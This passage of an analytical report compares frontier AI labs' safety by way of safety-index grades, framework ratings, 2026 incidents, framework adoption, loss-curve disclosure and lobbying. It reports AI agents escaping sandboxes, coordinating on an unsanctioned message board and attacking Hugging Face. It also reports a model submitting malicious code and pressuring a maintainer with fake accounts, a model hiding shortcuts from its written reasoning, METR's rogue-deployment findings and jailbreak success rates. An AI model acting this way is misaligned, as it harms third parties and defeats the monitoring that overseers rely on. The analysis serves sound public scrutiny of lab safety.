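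Results also depend on which safeguards are switched on. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested an early version with its outer filters off and found that the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. With all safeguards on, the model had refused these requests all along. A customer would have seen no difference between the two versions, but the second had an extra layer of protection. Comparing labs only on their finished products can therefore miss how close each product is to failing.

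### Ratings of what labs do and promise

The best-known comparison of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, on which 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

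The grades by area show where Anthropic's lead comes from:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

If you convert the letter grades back into points, about three-quarters of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. These are good to have, but they concern what a company promises, how it is organised and what it tells the public. Anthropic also leads on current harms, the area closest to measuring results, which combines safety tests with incidents, privacy and military work. It only ties with OpenAI on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as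 people.

The lead has shrunk since 2025. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and 2.67 in the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so it has hardly moved. OpenAI went from 2.10 to 2.31 and then slipped to 2.28, which cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.38. The panel and the headings changed a little between editions, so I wouldn't

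 read much into changes of a few hundredths of a point.

The institute acknowledges that the Index's main weakness is its evidence, which comes mostly from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. The institute has to assume that what companies say is true, and it cannot judge how well they protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose enough. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the worst incidents of the year came to light.

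Bias towards Anthropic is a smaller worry. One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, where Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin works. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". If graders like these put Anthropic first, favoritism probably wasn't the reason.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, rates only what each lab's safety framework commits it to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Anthropic's one-point lead is negligible because two reasonable readers could score the same passage differently. Its score is also for a policy it replaced in February 2026.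 SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

These scores rate promises, which companies can break. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised in its framework. They also put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments are more explicit, whereas the Index puts Google well ahead because it gives credit for research and other work. The two ratings are not independent even where they agree, because the Index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence.

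In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that making them very hard to shut down would get substantially easier for agents within months.

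METR had the evidence to compare the labs in a way nobody else could, but it chose not to publish a comparison. It also tried to avoid inviting others to compare them, partly to keep good relations with the companies. This may have been necessary to get four rivals to take part, but outsiders can't use the best-informed study of the labs' internal risks to judge which lab is safer.

### The incidents of 2026

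On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous cyberattack had hit its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into other companies.

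The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. Because the institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, the incident is better evidence about the model's behaviour than about those safeguards. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often.

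Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In August, it disclosed that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Many of the firms that supplied the contractors had no adequate way to screen out dangerous people.

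Anthropic later had a model search every message from that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, but it now thinks other undiscovered problems like this are more likely. Its risk report of February 2026, published while the filters were still off, did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

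In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less, which would have made it seem more honest to anyone reading its reasoning, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

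| Incident | Where the failure lay | Reported effect on outsiders | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Model behaviour and security | A break-in at another company | The victim noticed it |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | Model behaviour, and the tester's set-up | An attack on a real project, with no resulting harm | A government tester was running the model |
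| Anthropic's missing filters | Misuse safeguards and internal practice | No clear misuse found | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google's training error | Internal practice | None reported | Google disclosed it |

The Hugging Face attack looks the most serious because it had the greatest effect on someone who had not agreed to take part. Ranking the rest would be mostly guesswork. A model attacking a stranger's project is a different kind of failure from a filter being off for 11 months, and it may have been luck that the filter failure did no harm.

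### The lab that discloses most can look worst

The last column of the table is a reason to treat the whole list with caution. OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack secret once the victim had announced it, but Anthropic's missing filters and Google's training error would probably have stayed unknown if the companies had not disclosed them.

Suppose two labs each have ten serious failures in a year. One publishes eight of them, and the other publishes only the two that outsiders had already discovered. Counting published incidents would make the first lab look four times as dangerous. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its missing filters. The rivals may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and said nothing. Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly so that other developers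 will check for the same ones.

Some companies have almost no published safety record to criticise. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, and for just nine by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately, but their short lists of known failures are not evidence that their models are safe.

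Openness has the opposite effect on the ratings, because the Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for sharing information. Anthropic's candour therefore improves its grade and worsens its incident record without changing how dangerous its models are. A fairer comparison would rely on failures that come to light without the lab's cooperation, such as those found by victims or independent testers. Disclosing a failure shouldn't excuse it, though, so Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the missing filters but also blame for not noticing the problem for 11 months.

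### Why a handful of incidents proves little

Even if labs disclosed every serious incident, there would be too few to rank the labs by safety. If one lab had two in a year and another had four, those counts would be too small to show that the second lab was more dangerous, let alone twice as dangerous.

If the labs were in fact equally likely to have incidents, each of the six would be as likely to happen at one lab as at the other, like six tosses of a fair coin. There are 64 possible sequences. The first lab has no incidents in one of them, exactly one in six, and exactly two in 15, so the chance that it has two or fewer is

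(1 + 6 + 15) / 64 = 22/64 ≈ 0.34.

Two equally safe labs would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the first lab about a third of the time.

A comparison of incident counts can just as easily miss a real difference. Suppose the second lab is twice as dangerous, so that each incident has a two-thirds chance of happening there. By the usual 5 percent standard, only a split of six to nothing would count as good evidence against it, because two equally safe labs would produce a split of five to one or worse against the second lab 11 percent of the time. The chance that all six incidents happen at the second lab is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent, so the comparison would miss the twofold difference more than nine times out of ten.

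A two-to-one ratio would meet the 5 percent standard only after about 30 incidents, split 10 to 20, and nobody should want to wait for that many. The counts also mean little without knowing how much each lab was doing. If a lab with four incidents ran twice as many agents as a lab with two, their rates would be the same. It is also unclear what to count, since 700 agents joining one attack could be one incident or 700.

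Tests such as Gray Swan's deserve more weight than counts of a few incidents, because researchers can run every model many times under the same conditions. Those runs are not fully independent, since a model that cheats once in a scenario will probably cheat there again. But a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is much harder to attribute to chance than a gap between two incidents and four.

### Safer than rivals, or safe enough

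In April 2010, a month before the journalists published their figures on BP, an explosion at a Tesoro refinery in Washington state killed seven workers. This shows that a refinery could be safer than BP's and still be dangerous.

Gray Swan's attackers got past the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 2.9 percent of attempts, against 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. That is a real advantage for OpenAI. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 25 times would have about a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.971²⁵) of succeeding at least once against OpenAI's model, and an 80 percent chance against Google's. After 100 attempts the figures would be about 95 and 99.8 percent, and OpenAI's advantage would be almost gone. Real attempts aren't independent, and a lab can ban a user who keeps trying, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a lab that halves its failure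 rate may reduce the danger from a persistent attacker by much less than half.

The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute gave none of them more than a C+ overall or a D+ for existential safety. One expert complained that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would still score only 51 percent. Low scores were to be expected because they were measuring against industries with decades more practice, but a lab could be the best in its field by a wide margin and still fall far short of what we demand of an airline.

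To say whether a lab is safe enough, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate, and that many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In 2026 the institute's graders found that labs still rarely expressed their thresholds in numbers. An outsider can therefore sometimes tell which lab is ahead on safety, but has no stated limit for judging whether that lab is too dangerous.

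## Do rivals adopt the lab's standards?

OpenAI's models are about as hard to misuse as Anthropic's on the tests that compare them directly. Anthropic deserves credit for OpenAI's results only if OpenAI took its precautions because Anthropic had taken them first.

Most of the good a careful firm can do depends on its rivals adopting its practices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four labs each create a quarter of the industry's risk, and one finds a practice that cuts its own risk by 20 percent. Total risk falls by 5 percent if only that lab uses the practice, and by 20 percent if all four do. If the firm also makes the whole field hurry, the added risk could easily cancel the 5 percent reduction, so its claim that it should lead may depend on the other labs adopting the practice.

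### Seat belts, chemical plants and guns

In 1959, Volvo began fitting its cars with a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. The belt crossed the chest as well as the lap, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free. In 1967, Bohlin published a study of 28,000 crashes. Unbelted people had died at all speeds, but nobody wearing the belt had died below 60 miles per hour. American regulators required belts in new cars from 1968.

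Rivals had little reason to resist a cheap, proven design that did not hurt their sales. But even with belts fitted, only about one American driver in seven wore one in the early 1980s. That share rose steeply only after states began to require belt use, starting with New York in 1984. Although the design was free, it took one law to get belts into every car and further laws to get people to wear them.

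The chemical industry's standard spread faster but achieved less. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association responded by requiring its members to sign up to Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on pollution, accidents and transport. For more than a decade, the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no real penalty for members who ignored the codes.

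Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighted each chemical by how toxic it is, and worked out how dirty each plant was for its size and line of business. They then compared members' progress with non-members' between 1987 and 1996. The industry got cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members, even though members had started out dirtier and so should have had more easy improvements to make.

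Firms that join a programme may differ from other firms in ways that affect their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 1,759 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins with all its plants at once, so the characteristics of its other plants help predict whether a given plant is a member, but shouldn't otherwise affect how much that plant pollutes. Using only the differences in membership predicted this way, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

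In a companion study, the same two researchers found that membership in the programme did cut the likelihood of accidents, by more than two-thirds. Members may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion wrecks the owner's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

In March 2000, Smith & Wesson, then the largest American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration that no other big gun maker signed. Facing lawsuits from several cities, it agreed to supply locks with its guns, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and sell only through dealers who accepted strict rules, including a background check for every sale at a gun show. The National Rifle Association accused it of surrender, and gun owners boycotted it. The company's British owner had paid about $112 million for it in 1987 and sold it for $15 million in 2001.

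Gun locks, the least expensive part of the deal, did spread. Several large makers had already promised to supply them, and in 2005 Congress required a lock or similar device with nearly every handgun that a licensed dealer sold. But the same law shielded the industry from most lawsuits of the kind that had pushed Smith & Wesson to negotiate, and rivals did not adopt the deal's rules for dealers.

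These cases suggest that cheap technical fixes can spread with a little pressure, but restraint that reduces sales spreads only if firms that refuse face a law or some other sanction. A published method for detecting misuse is more like a seat belt, while holding back a profitable model is more like the dealer rules, so we shouldn't expect rivals to hold back theirs just because they admire the decision.

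### How to tell copying from coincidence

A rival has adopted the lab's standards only if it acted after the lab did and wasn't already planning to. The content of the policies matters too, since two firms could both write a "safety policy" with little in common. If the rival uses the same unusual categories or thresholds as the lab, it probably drew on the lab's document. Someone also has to check whether the rival does what it wrote, since Responsible Care would have passed the tests of timing and content.

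Even a rival that passes all three may have had another reason to act. Labs hire from the same pool, read the same research and get the same requests from governments. If rivals did nothing for a year after the first firm moved and then all acted within weeks of an official deadline, the deadline probably influenced them more than the first firm's example did.

### The spread of safety frameworks

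Safety frameworks are Anthropic's best example of rivals adopting its standards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, credits Anthropic with publishing the first such framework and counts 11 other companies that followed. It adds that many of those companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

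| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP | Voluntary |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks by February 2025 | A public promise to governments |
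| July 2025 | The EU publishes a Code of Practice that asks developers of the most advanced models for a framework | A way of complying with a binding law |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which has similar aims | Law, taking effect in 2027 |

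Both the timing and the content of the frameworks are consistent with rivals adopting the lab's standards. All three labs' frameworks name dangerous capabilities, set levels at which each becomes a serious concern, and tie those levels to safeguards. But Google's first framework did not match the most demanding part of Anthropic's first policy, a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. Google said it would either put work on hold or introduce additional protocols in that case, so it could continue without pausing.

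The nonprofit now called METR had helped to develop the idea before Anthropic announced its policy, and the British government asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In October, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was working on its own policy. OpenAI may have been reacting to Anthropic, or it may have started earlier. Several of the later adopters, including Meta and Amazon, published their frameworks around the Seoul deadline, which suggests that they were responding mainly to governments.

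Anthropic probably deserves credit for supplying a worked example when governments were looking for one, a contribution similar to Volvo's. Without that example, governments would probably still have asked for safety policies, but they might have received vaguer ones.

### Whether firms kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score how well 16 companies had kept promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. On protecting trained models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the scores don't count security measures it hasn't disclosed.

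The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a framework or didn't. Sixteen companies signed at the summit. By Williams and Freund's count, only 12 companies in the world, including Anthropic, had such a framework in early 2026, so at least four signatories had missed the deadline by about a year. Publishing a framework is also easier than writing a good one. Stelling and colleagues scored the contents of 12 frameworks in 2025, and even the best received only about a third of the available marks.

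Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be breaking the law, whereas before it would have faced only an argument about hypocrisy. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "High" for cyber risk, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

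California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to have a framework, but it lets them decide most of what the framework says and doesn't require them to adopt Anthropic's version. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so a promise that appears only in its RSP may not bind it under SB 53.

### Recruitment as the mechanism

Governments account for much of the spread of these standards, but Amodei emphasises what recruits tell the companies they turn down. He writes that people underestimate such effects because they are implicit and decentralised. He may be right, but those qualities also make the effects hard for anyone else to check.

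His account has three steps: recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, rivals learn of this, and rivals change what they do. Some evidence supports the first. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But Anthropic was growing fast and its shares were a promising investment, so we can't tell from this figure how many engineers came because of its safety practices.

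Almost no public evidence supports the other two steps. Rivals know what candidates say when they turn down a job, but none has published it. Amodei could help by naming one practice and saying when recruits began to mention it and when a particular competitor changed course. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI has copied in a narrower form, would be a good first example.

If recruits drive the process, as this account holds, practices they can see should spread further than practices they can't. The White House scores fit this prediction, since companies did worst on security, which outsiders can barely see. But security is also expensive, and expense could explain the low scores just as well, as the gun dealer example suggests.

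### Standards that spread downwards

Competition can also lower standards. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's policy came to allow this. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer, not necessarily a bad actor, was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

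In April 2025, six months after Anthropic's second version, OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework. It said it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing. In its 2025 framework, Google presented its stronger security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions achieve little if others take none.

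The escape clause is nearly as good an example of a spreading standard as the framework itself, judged by timing and content. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have responded to the same competitive pressure. Either way, if both labs have such clauses, one could decide that its rival's safeguards are too weak and relax its own, which would give the rival grounds to relax further.

Anthropic's previous RSP started with strict future safeguards, which the company would lower if competitors did not match them. The February 2026 version, which also dropped the pause pledge, starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place, but they worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP will treat the change as permission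 to weaken their own.

The new policy also has a clause that works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it promises to make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy this clause. It would help good ideas spread quickly among labs that all adopted it, but the cost condition would limit this mainly to inexpensive safeguards.

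Zarkesh writes that Anthropic decided to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a customer does with its models, but reversed the decision because of competitive pressure. Records help a lab notice misuse, but some business customers don't want anyone to keep them. If rivals still offer the arrangement, a lab that ends it can expect to lose those customers.

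### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI took the lead on a different kind of openness when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and the overall loss is the average over the test text. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that perfectly predicted perfectly predictable text would have a loss of zero.

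Labs guard their pretraining loss figures because competitors can use them to judge how good a company's underlying models are. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI released the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders had already suspected that progress was speeding up, and the figures let them measure by how much.

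Pachocki wants to slow the industry down by having developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data would help competitors but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

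Zarkesh, who knows how closely labs protect such data, called the release "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He acknowledged that OpenAI might expect to benefit commercially from limits based on loss. But he worried about how Anthropic, his former employer, would respond. Any mechanism for slowing down will have flaws, so Anthropic could always find reasonable arguments against one, and he thought even its own staff might struggle to separate those arguments from the company's interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

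Anthropic replied on 4 December, eight days after Zarkesh first posted his letter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also set out three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss, two of which Lorica (2026) summarises in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Labs could get around the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good results and brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

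Kaplan's objections are poor evidence of bias, though someone who shares Zarkesh's worry could see them as the kind of reasonable objections Zarkesh predicted. People outside Anthropic raised similar ones. Pachocki himself had listed the failure to count progress outside pretraining as a weakness. Larsen and colleagues, who strongly favour slowing down, think a limit on loss would be good but worse than other options, partly because labs could game it. A better test of bias is whether Anthropic accepts an imperfect limit that would slow it down.

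The exchange is also a better example of standards transfer than most, because we can date each step. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace itself, and Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, which required no sacrifice from them. In November, Pachocki cited the need for shared measures, linked to Amodei's essay, and disclosed something valuable. Anthropic made a comparable disclosure within weeks. Each company influenced the other, and OpenAI, whose leaders Anthropic's founders had not trusted, made such a disclosure first.

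No lab has yet agreed to a limit, however. Publishing a graph is cheap compared with leaving a better model untrained.

### Turning a standard into law

A law can bind the firms that Volvo's example and the chemical industry's codes never persuaded, and it spares careful firms from losing business to them. If a lab can help pass a strong law, that may be the most valuable way for it to spread its standards. Anthropic says it cannot adopt some safeguards unless its rivals do too. Williams and Freund argue that it should therefore push hard for rules that would make its rivals adopt them. In early 2026, they thought it was not pushing as hard as this reasoning required.

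Its record was nonetheless better than its main rivals'.

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 | Sought changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| SB 53 in 2025 | Endorsed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Did not endorse it |
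| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Overriding state AI laws, in 2025 | Amodei fought an attempt to do so without any federal rules | Asked Washington to do so | Asked Washington to do so |

Political donations also differed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation.

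In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in how strong it turned out. Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, days before the final votes, when most of the drafting was over. The endorsement may have helped persuade a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, and the company may have done more in private. But outsiders can't tell how much difference Anthropic made.

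The federal draft that Politico published in October 2026 is the main evidence against Anthropic here. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

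The court would not have to defer to the department or the independent evaluators. Hashim adds that it would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. A judge would be unlikely to ignore that harm, since the government would have to show an imminent catastrophe. But the wording still favours the company.

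The other main complaint was about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state ones. The draft would have displaced much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Anthropic was proposing to replace a law that Amodei cites as one of the company's achievements. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

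Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would pre-empt many of the same state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an early version of that bill would have done so for three years. The two proposals differ more in what the states would get in return. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for outside evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the labs they assess, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic's draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to raise standards later, so only Congress could raise them.

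Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on labs' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would remove so much state law.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices, and left out newer ones such as pacing. He called the wording on pre-emption "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, arguing that lawmakers will treat a company's draft as what it is asking for. He seems right, because a company usually gets no more than its lobbyists first propose, so a draft that starts with weak blocking powers is unlikely to end with strong ones.

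Amodei has since moved closer to the critics. In November, he wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval. In early December, Amodei went further in a post on X, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He conceded that the pre-emption clause was too broad and that the document should not have looked like a finished bill. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation, and said that it would support mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves.

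If Anthropic backs a bill with those terms and presses for it when the votes are close, it will have done more to raise its rivals' standards than any framework it has published has done. So far, the only detailed text for federal legislation known to have come from the company would have given the government less power over dangerous models than the main alternative.

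## Does the lab's income depend on the hazard?

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, announced in 2016 that it wanted to replace cigarettes with products that don't burn tobacco. Those products, mainly heated tobacco sticks and nicotine pouches, earned it almost nothing at the time. Philip Morris International (2025) reported that they made up 41 percent of net revenue in the third quarter of 2025, up 2.9 percentage points in a year. That is progress, but the company had aimed to pass 50 percent by 2025. At 2.9 points a year, it would still be selling cigarettes in the mid-2040s.

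Even the revenue share can mislead, because it rises whenever the newer products grow faster than cigarettes, whether or not people smoke less. In 2024 the share rose even though the company's cigarette shipments also rose slightly, to about 617 billion. Tobacco Reporter's *PMI Reports Strong Q3 Based on Smoke-Free Surge* (2025) reports that shipments were falling by 3.2 percent a year later. The revenue share and cigarette shipments, tracked together over several years, are much better evidence than the pledge of whether the company is leaving the cigarette business.

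### When the product is also the hazard

A tobacco company can list its income from cigarettes and nicotine pouches separately because they are different products. An AI lab sells capability, which is also what makes its models dangerous. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank can also find it for a thief. If hazard-dependent revenue meant all income from capable models, every frontier lab would fail the test for the same reason, and we couldn't use it to distinguish between them.

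A more useful question is what a lab would lose if it kept selling its existing models but stopped training more capable ones. If the existing models really are low-risk, the lab could stop the more dangerous activity and lose only the income that depends on the next model. This assumes that someone has judged the existing models correctly, and Anthropic has already had to raise one of its own risk ratings after the fact.

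Income from an old model also fades as rivals release better ones. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, observes that a lab's brand tends to depend on its best model, or on whichever good-enough model is cheapest. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 144 percent in the second, but only about 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals'. Revenue still grew by almost half in that period, so a few months behind did not drive customers away in large numbers.

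How much a lab would lose by stopping therefore depends on what its rivals do. If all the labs stopped together, customers would have nowhere better to go, and the labs would keep most of their existing income. A lab that stopped alone could lose much of its income within a year or two. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that, apart from embedded evaluators, the company would not pace itself unless the whole industry did. A month later, however, Anthropic announced a training delay of its own.

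### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gave outsiders their first detailed look at a frontier lab's finances. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, slightly above the $16.8 billion figure it had given investors earlier that month. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, so the net loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

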